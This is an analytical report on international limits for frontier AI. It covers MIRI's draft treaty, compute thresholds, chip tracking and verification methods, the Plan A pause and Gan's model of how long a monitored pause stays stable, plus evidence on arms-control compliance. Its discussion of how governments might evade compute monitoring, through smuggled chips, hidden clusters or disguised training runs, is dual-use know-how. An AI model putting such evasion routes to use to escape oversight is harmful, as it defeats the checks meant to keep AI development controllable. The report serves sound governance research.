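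Trump gives a different reason for opposing limits. He has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that on 29 September, just after agreeing to the dialogue, he said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

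He sounded more open afterwards. According to Frudd, he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars in value. That position could allow light national rules that the two governments coordinate, but it would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that stopped companies from building better models.

Better monitoring could address Sacks's objection but not Trump's. In the two-state example, Sacks claims that q, the chance of noticing a breach, is too low, while Trump objects to R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Even if China kept to a limit perfectly, the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, which Trump seems to value more than whatever safety the limit would provide.

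The size of the American lead makes agreement harder for China too. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1964 and agreed to limit its missiles only after catching up. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

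European governments are more willing to negotiate. EU ministers meeting in Brussels on 1 December called for stronger international cooperation on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary's technology minister asked the EU to initiate an international agreement. France's minister wanted Europe to play an important part in shaping safety rules, and Estonia's said a shared understanding of the risks was needed. But Europe has few frontier developers to restrain, and Germany's digital minister said at the same meeting that it needed to catch up with the leaders.

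## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and how it would be checked

David Sacks's argument that nobody could verify a Chinese commitment on AI is hard to judge without knowing what China would promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has proposed detailed terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft agreement has fifteen articles and would be led by the United States and China. It would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government wants this yet, and they call their numbers guesses for negotiators to revise.

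Their case for restraint changes the payoffs in the two-state example, where cheating on a partner who keeps the limit brings 4 and mutual restraint brings 3. They report that many experts see about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. For a government that accepts this figure, cheating is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × D, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. That is less than 3 whenever D is above 6, and a government would surely rate extinction as worse than that. So a government that believed the warning would have no reason to cheat. The agreement still needs inspectors, because some governments may not believe the warning and none can be sure what the others believe.

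### Limits on training, chips and research

The main limits count floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs while training a model.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
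| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A ban on training above 10^24 operations would cover models of a size that is no longer unusual. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk only above 10^25, ten times as high (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods will make models of the same size more capable. People could keep using existing models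 under the treaty.

The limit on unmonitored chips makes the training limit slow to break. Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and that training uses 40% of this speed. With 10,000 chips, a training run reaches 10^24 operations in

10^24/(10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 250,000 seconds,

or about 69 hours. With 16 chips it takes about five years. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform about twice as fast, and 50% use. Their figures are 1.2 days for 10,000 chips and two years for 16.

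Better algorithms would undermine this protection. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about three weeks what would now take them five years. Eventually even home computers might be enough.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training outside monitored facilities, and more advanced chips. Research on single applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are essential to frontier development.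 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also review training data, but warns that it may be hard to define which improvements in data an agreement should forbid.

The research rules are the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to work on a different approach to AI. A breach could be small and look much like permitted work, as could a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

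### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips and coordinate monitoring. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but only for thirty days. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would sit above the technical body. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

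Under the draft treaty, a member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious gap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes to stop it.

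*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create a 15-member council that could approve inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so none of them could block an inspection alone. The United States and China might well refuse this arrangement, as Stalin refused to give up his veto in 1946.

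To compensate for the veto, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China also check on each other independently. Each would use its own satellites and spies, and would receive everything the technical body learns. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could also end that access. Like the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, these rules would give outsiders a reason to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join as an ordinary member because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections by special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

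If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally start with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and limit harm to civilians where practical. It could not annex territory. The attacker would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the attack afterwards.

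These powers would apply to both members and non-members. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but their promise would not bind a country that had never joined.

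Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 as precedents for using force. But the strikes on Iran also caused inspectors to lose track of its uranium. Neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas China does, and an attack on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. The threat of attack is therefore weakest against one of the two countries most able to break the agreement.

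### Finding the chips

Each member would have to declare its clusters above the 16-chip limit and update the declaration every 90 days. Other members would compare the declaration with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. The table's power figures are based on an assumed 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling. Its training times use the 40% assumption from above.

| H100 chips in one cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When monitoring should begin |
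|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 69 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 9 to 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 5 years | Within two years |

The most dangerous clusters are thus the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The schedule in the table comes from an appendix to the draft. Article V gives members only 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared facilities, which looks optimistic.

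The register would also start with a large uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is 6,250 times the number of chips the treaty would allow in one unmonitored cluster. Large plutonium plants have a similar accounting problem, but smuggled chips are dangerous mainly in large clusters, which need a lot of electricity.

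New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate their production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. American export controls already depend on knowing where chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using these controls to test methods for a later agreement, such as video inspections of data centres and short-notice requests for buyers to return chips.

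### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre must still determine whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods of control by how close they were to use in April 2026. The table lists some of them.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
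| Power monitoring | Heavy computing, but not its purpose | Usable now as a rough check |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job looks like training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counter on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research and development |
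| Proof of training | Whether a declared run took place as described | Needs research and development |
| Chips that need several governments' approval to train | Whether all of them consented | Speculative |

The location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a few thousandths of a second, the chip cannot be on another continent.

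Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators made no attempt to disguise it. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 computing jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software classified 95% of both kinds correctly, it would flag an average of 9.5 forbidden jobs and 49.5 permitted ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be real. Inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anybody.

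Proof of training would work like an audit. The developer would regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and a record of the data used, and give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, 60 checks would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The audit could not reveal undeclared chips, because it would cover only the training that the developer declared.

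Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception, because Ansari counts it among the core methods and it already works. The draft treaty relies on it at first, giving inspectors continuing access to the chips, and would make members switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Governments could therefore check a limit on declared chips fairly well today if they let foreign officials into their data centres, but methods that reveal less are still missing.

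In 2023 Baker concluded from the nuclear record that verifying AI treaties could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties was. That would require methods of inspecting chips without revealing secrets, and Ansari's ratings show that these methods are still unfinished. Baker also recommended starting with a limited system and expanding it, since every strong nuclear system had followed a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were, so disclosing the location of data centres need not be an obstacle.

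### An IAEA for AI

Many writers want an international agency to do this work, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar agency in 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that AI changes faster than institutions do. They add that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

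The IAEA depends on the Security Council to act on its reports. MIRI's draft avoids this dependence by letting each member act on its own evidence. But the member judging the evidence could be the accused country's main rival, and a mistaken or dishonest accusation could lead to an attack.

### Between missiles and germs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone" of technologies that are widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Daley places the computing behind frontier AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is a large industrial site that other countries can see, but it may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces.

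The draft's rules are meant to make forbidden AI easier to distinguish from permitted AI. Any cluster above 16 chips outside a declared facility would be a breach, whatever its purpose. The Baruch Plan would have treated enrichment plants under national control the same way. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips so that they could run a finished model but not train a large one. These measures might move AI out of the dead zone and into the group where Vaynman and Volpe think agreements are possible with restricted inspections. They would not reduce integration, so inspectors would still be close to other secrets.

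This approach is possible because chips are scarce, but trained models are much harder to control. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them for almost nothing, and many developers publish them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If the gap stays that short, governments that notice a dangerous ability in a new closed model will have only a few months before anyone can download a similar model. Even if a training ban prevented new models, governments could not recall those already published.

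Companies can also make a model more capable without new training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. The number of operations used to train a model is therefore an imperfect measure of its danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open whether someone could break a limit using consumer chips instead of specialised ones.

The draft also assumed that running existing models would do little to advance AI research, which Scher and colleagues thought was roughly true in August 2025. That was no longer true by August 2026, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. An agreement made now would have to monitor some uses of existing models as well as training, which Scher and colleagues warned would require more intrusive checks.

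### When better monitoring is better spying

Daley fears that attempts to strengthen verification could make agreement harder. A government that worries about what a rival might learn from monitoring data shares less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether that government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying again.

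AI speeds up the cycle, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to extract other information from the same data. Records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better software.

In the inspection example used earlier, better monitoring is harmful only if it increases the secrets revealed by a larger factor than it increases detection. An agreement was possible only if c, the military advantage inspectors gained for each unit of detection, was no more than 20. Suppose c starts at 10. If better software doubles both detection and the secrets revealed, c stays at 10, and inspectors can get the same assurance from half the access. If detection doubles but the secrets revealed grow fivefold, c rises to 25 and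 no deal is possible.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should pass on only the information needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country should be able to confirm that it does. The sensor developed for the INF Treaty did something similar for missiles. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, according to Daley, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also recommends that experts from both sides test the methods together before governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for two decades before the comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996, but there is much less time to do it for AI.

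MIRI's draft only partly meets this standard. It lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors. But it bars the technical body from filtering what it sends to Washington and Beijing, the two governments with the most to gain from each other's secrets. Removing that provision would make inspections easier to accept, though each government would have to place more trust in the technical body's conclusions.

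Daley's example is a milder agreement, in which the two countries would declare and monitor large training runs but could still carry them out. Even this would appeal to the leading country only if it doubted that a short lead would become permanent. A ban would require more of both countries, so the prospect of a permanent lead would weigh more heavily against it.

### Counting a general-purpose technology

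Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to a general-purpose technology, because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. They also expect that China would cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. They want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing on its own, and to move as fast as it can. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing the "category error" charge.

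This objection is strong against a treaty that limits how people use AI, but weaker against MIRI's draft, which limits chips and large training runs and mostly leaves the use of existing models alone. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative depends on the same physical inputs. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use much of the same information to check a treaty. Smuggling that defeats the tracking would weaken export controls as well as the treaty.

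Export controls help the United States even if they only slow China down, whereas a single undetected project could defeat a ban on superintelligence. But export controls do not stop an American company from building a dangerous system. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention gives some support to Dodge and Hochberg's prediction about cheating, but that treaty had no inspectors, and the best-inspected nuclear treaties that Baker studied did much better. Their claim that Beijing strongly prefers arms control on AI is harder to reconcile with its hostile response to Amodei's proposal to slow down. If China wanted a limit mainly to hold back the United States while it cheated, it had a reason to welcome the proposal.

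## How long a mutual pause could last

Inspectors may be able to enforce a limit on AI when governments sign it but not a few years later, because AI changes faster than missile silos, which were as easy to count in 2026 as in 1972. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for two rival countries that agree to stop improving their AI. Gan finds that such a pause can stop being worthwhile for both countries even if neither has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

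### Plan A

Gan's main test case is Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and would pause in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts. They would restart in 2040, after existing systems had worked for 60 months on making superintelligence safe.

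Each country would audit the other's data centres, and the planners expect to track about 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, gives reasons not to let the pause last for decades. Arms agreements tend to break down, as New START did. A government could use hidden chips to build a dangerous system, though the planners think this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a small laboratory train such a system.

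A Plan A co-author's post, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, estimates about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years, and about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. If that first risk is the same every year, it is about 29% over a five-year pause.

### Why the response window shrinks

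In Gan's model one country leads and the other follows six months behind. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge from the leader. Its capability, F_B, grows at the speed

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − F_B, 0).

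The first term is the follower's own research:

- t is the time in months since the pause began.
- a is the speed at which the follower's own research would advance at t = 0 if its capability were 0.
- γ is the monthly growth rate of its research capacity. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.
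- φ measures how much AI models speed up research. It rises tenfold between capability 0 and capability 1.

The second term is diffusion. F is the leader's capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in the main example. The "max" stops diffusion once the follower has caught up.

Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

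Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so e^(γt) keeps growing while F and F_B stay fixed. If the follower secretly resumes work after 24 months, it has four times its original research capacity and catches the leader in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example.

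### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

In Gan's main example, a country receives a payoff of 3.2 if it cheats while its partner keeps the limit (T), 2.5 if both keep it (R), and 1.0 if both cheat (P). The letters are those of the two-state example and differ from Gan's. R is well above P because Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if they race, and because racing costs more.

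Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a breach, and w the response window in months. The chance of exposing the breach in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the victim restarts its programme and the cheat gets only P. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

R ≥ e^(−mw)·T + (1 − e^(−mw))·P,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

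A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country η for every unit of m, and a country will pay no more than it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most (R − P)/η. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the countries will pay for:

ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w ≤ (R − P)/η.

If the countries differ, the left side applies to the country that is harder to deter and the right side to the one less willing to pay. Gan sets η at 27, which makes the right side 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The logarithm is 0.383, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

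| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, a pause with enough monitoring is worth less to each country than the 1.00 it would get from racing, so both would rather race. Changing the terms of the agreement or the cost of monitoring moves that date.

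| Case | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |

Shared safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. That raises R, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months is the point after which a cheater could no longer catch up before the example's scheduled restart at month 36. The model stops applying then, but cooperation has not failed.

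All these dates fall well short of the 60 months in Plan A. Extending Gan's equation to a pause of that length gives a window of just over one month near the end. Cooperation could last that long only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what it does in the main example.

The monitoring in the model is also quite weak. At the start of the pause, it would have only about a 32% chance of exposing a breach in time. That is enough to deter cheating given these payoffs, but a government that feared superintelligence would probably want better odds. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%, m would have to be about 0.19, more than three times the level either country would pay for.

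### How far the dates apply to Plan A

Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. Other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives an 18-month full-speed transition and a 75% risk of AI takeover as example numbers and stresses how uncertain both are. The direction of Gan's result is therefore more reliable than the dates.

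Computing power would also grow more slowly under Plan A than in the model. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the planners expect it to grow by about 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040, while Gan assumes it quadruples every year. In the main example, cooperation fails once the follower's research capacity has roughly tripled. That would take nearly five years at the midpoint of the planners' range, about 58% a year, and a little over three years at the top. With slower growth, the pause might last most or all of the planned 60 months.

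Other features of Plan A would make the window shorter. Gan's example freezes the leader at capability 0, but Plan A pauses near the top of the scale, where the same computing power produces research ten times as fast. Plan A would also narrow the gap in computing power between the two countries. Forethought reports that the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power and China 8% before the deal, but 35% and 20% by 2040. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and cooperation never starts at the baseline cost of monitoring.

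The window shrinks only if the cheater's computing power keeps growing. Under Plan A, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to audited data centres, so a project that relied on chips hidden before the deal could not keep growing. The model better fits a government that secretly uses its declared data centres for forbidden research, which monitoring at those centres would have to detect.

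Gan also has to assume that the victim of cheating would respond. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as it does along the path Gan simulates, the leader does better by waiting than by restarting. A cheat would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, which makes the threat to restart believable. At that level of risk, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

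Plan A relies on a harsher threat. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its in Canada, so that each could easily destroy the other's. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return and the cheat might already have copied its best models elsewhere. Forethought leans towards banning new computing capacity at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. The ban would stop new chips from shortening the response window, but better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Plan A also considers large models whose reasoning people can read safer than smaller, more efficient ones.

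The most important omission is the harm that inspection can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman describe; η covers only the resources that monitoring uses. Suppose the secrets exposed also grow in proportion to m and harm each country by 20 per unit, on top of the 27. The total would then reach 47, the level above which cooperation cannot start even on the first day.

The model also leaves out false alarms and the possibility of renewing the agreement. False alarms would make a pause harder to sustain, while the prospect of renewal could make it easier, as repetition does in the two-state example.

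### Deciding when the limits should end

If a pause becomes harder to enforce each year, its members need to know what would let them end it safely. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch and threaten each other but contains no actual procedures for making decisions.

Older treaties offer little guidance on when a pause should end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the nuclear ban treaty of 2017, and none includes criteria for judging whether it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a state may withdraw before then. A ban on smallpox weapons doesn't need such criteria because it is meant to be permanent, but most proposed limits on AI are meant to end, because members would be giving up large economic benefits.

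Finke assumes a ceiling on training compute that members raise in steps, and compares the conditions that could trigger each increase. A good condition should, in Finke's order of importance, track the real danger, leave states some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
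| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Members create a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Members might require a mathematical proof that a system obeys certain rules, or a test in which well-paid attackers fail to make it produce harmful output. AI companies would have a strong incentive to pass any such test whether or not their systems had become safer. If the condition were based on incidents instead, someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

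Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the details for later, but it imposed no limits in the meantime. Finke wants limits from the start because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

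The plan's weakness is that an extension needs the members' consent, so a government that wanted to race could refuse and wait for the limits to expire. Finke expects AI developers who are confident that the limits will expire to spend the final period preparing. They could also stockpile chips, since a ceiling on training does not limit chip purchases. At the growth rate in Gan's model, research capacity would be 32 times as high after five years, so a race that began then would be much faster than one that began today.

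Finke bases the four months' notice for withdrawal after extraordinary events on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest builders have taken about four months to build one, though the quickest plan for one that draws a gigawatt takes 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training. With a longer notice period, the outsider could train while the member was still bound.

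This works only if members notice the construction immediately and building does not get faster. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because governments' use of such clauses in the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty has been controversial.

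## Statistical evidence on whether treaties work

Gan had to invent the payoffs for a pause on AI because no governments have tried one. Researchers have used the long record of older treaties to study whether joining a treaty changes how countries behave. They cannot determine this from a single case, but with many countries or treaties, they can at least compare members with similar non-members.

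### Why high compliance proves little

Governments choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose ones they can easily keep. This creates what statisticians call a selection problem. Suppose that 100 countries could join a ban on some weapon, and only ten of them want the weapon. The other 90 join and comply, while the ten stay out and five of them build it. Members then have a better record than non-members, even though the treaty hasn't changed any country's behavior.

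Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied which states ratify treaties that ban nuclear weapons from whole regions. Among the 109 states eligible to join one, those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. These states have the most reason to want a bomb or the best chance of building one.

In the early 1990s the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued from the compliance record that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and that most breaches are not deliberate. Many breaches happen because the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or its economy or society has changed in ways it could not control. In their view, punishment does little good in such cases, and retaliation can also hurt members that have complied. They preferred better procedures for settling disputes,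 technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is high but rejected this explanation. They compared the argument to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They called a treaty's equivalent of difficulty its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

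Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth matters. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and give next year's payoff 0.95 times the weight of this year's. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the agreement. The threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat to abandon the agreement permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that cannot threaten much will therefore sign shallow agreements and keep them, and an observer may conclude that threats are unnecessary.

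Many famous treaties look shallow by this standard. SALT I froze launchers for land-based missiles at roughly the existing number, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues also cite early research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mainly wrote down cuts that producers were already prepared to make. That may be true of the 1987 schedule, but not of the complete phase-out that replaced it. The INF Treaty and START are harder for the theory to explain, because both made deep cuts without formal penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues answer that it is unclear how much difference the treaties made, since the Soviet system that had built the missiles was disappearing.

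Trade provides more support, because enforcement grew as agreements required more of states. When GATT's members agreed on much larger cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where an offender can no longer veto retaliation.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which Downs and colleagues call the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, also had the most breaches. Some of their examples of breaches are weaker than others. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, but the navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. That is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, 20% over its announced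 size, is harder to excuse. Washington failed to detect most of the Japanese breaches because its spies could count ships but not weigh them.

States have breached weapons and ozone treaties both innocently and deliberately. Russia and the United States missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons because the work proved slow and costly, and China stopped its illegal CFC-11 producers without facing punishment. Iraq's secret uranium enrichment and the Soviet biological weapons programme were deliberate. If researchers only count breaches, innocent ones may well look typical, but a single deliberate breach can matter more than all the missed deadlines together.

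### The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Sceptics have raised this doubt about the NPT more than about most treaties. They argue that it doesn't restrain its members, because most had no plans for a bomb when they joined. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

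Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to remove the selection problem. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes their method in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Their data consist of country-years, such as Brazil in 1985. They first used what they knew about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty, as a stand-in for how much its government wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. They then paired each member with a non-member that looked very similar on this and other measures, and compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

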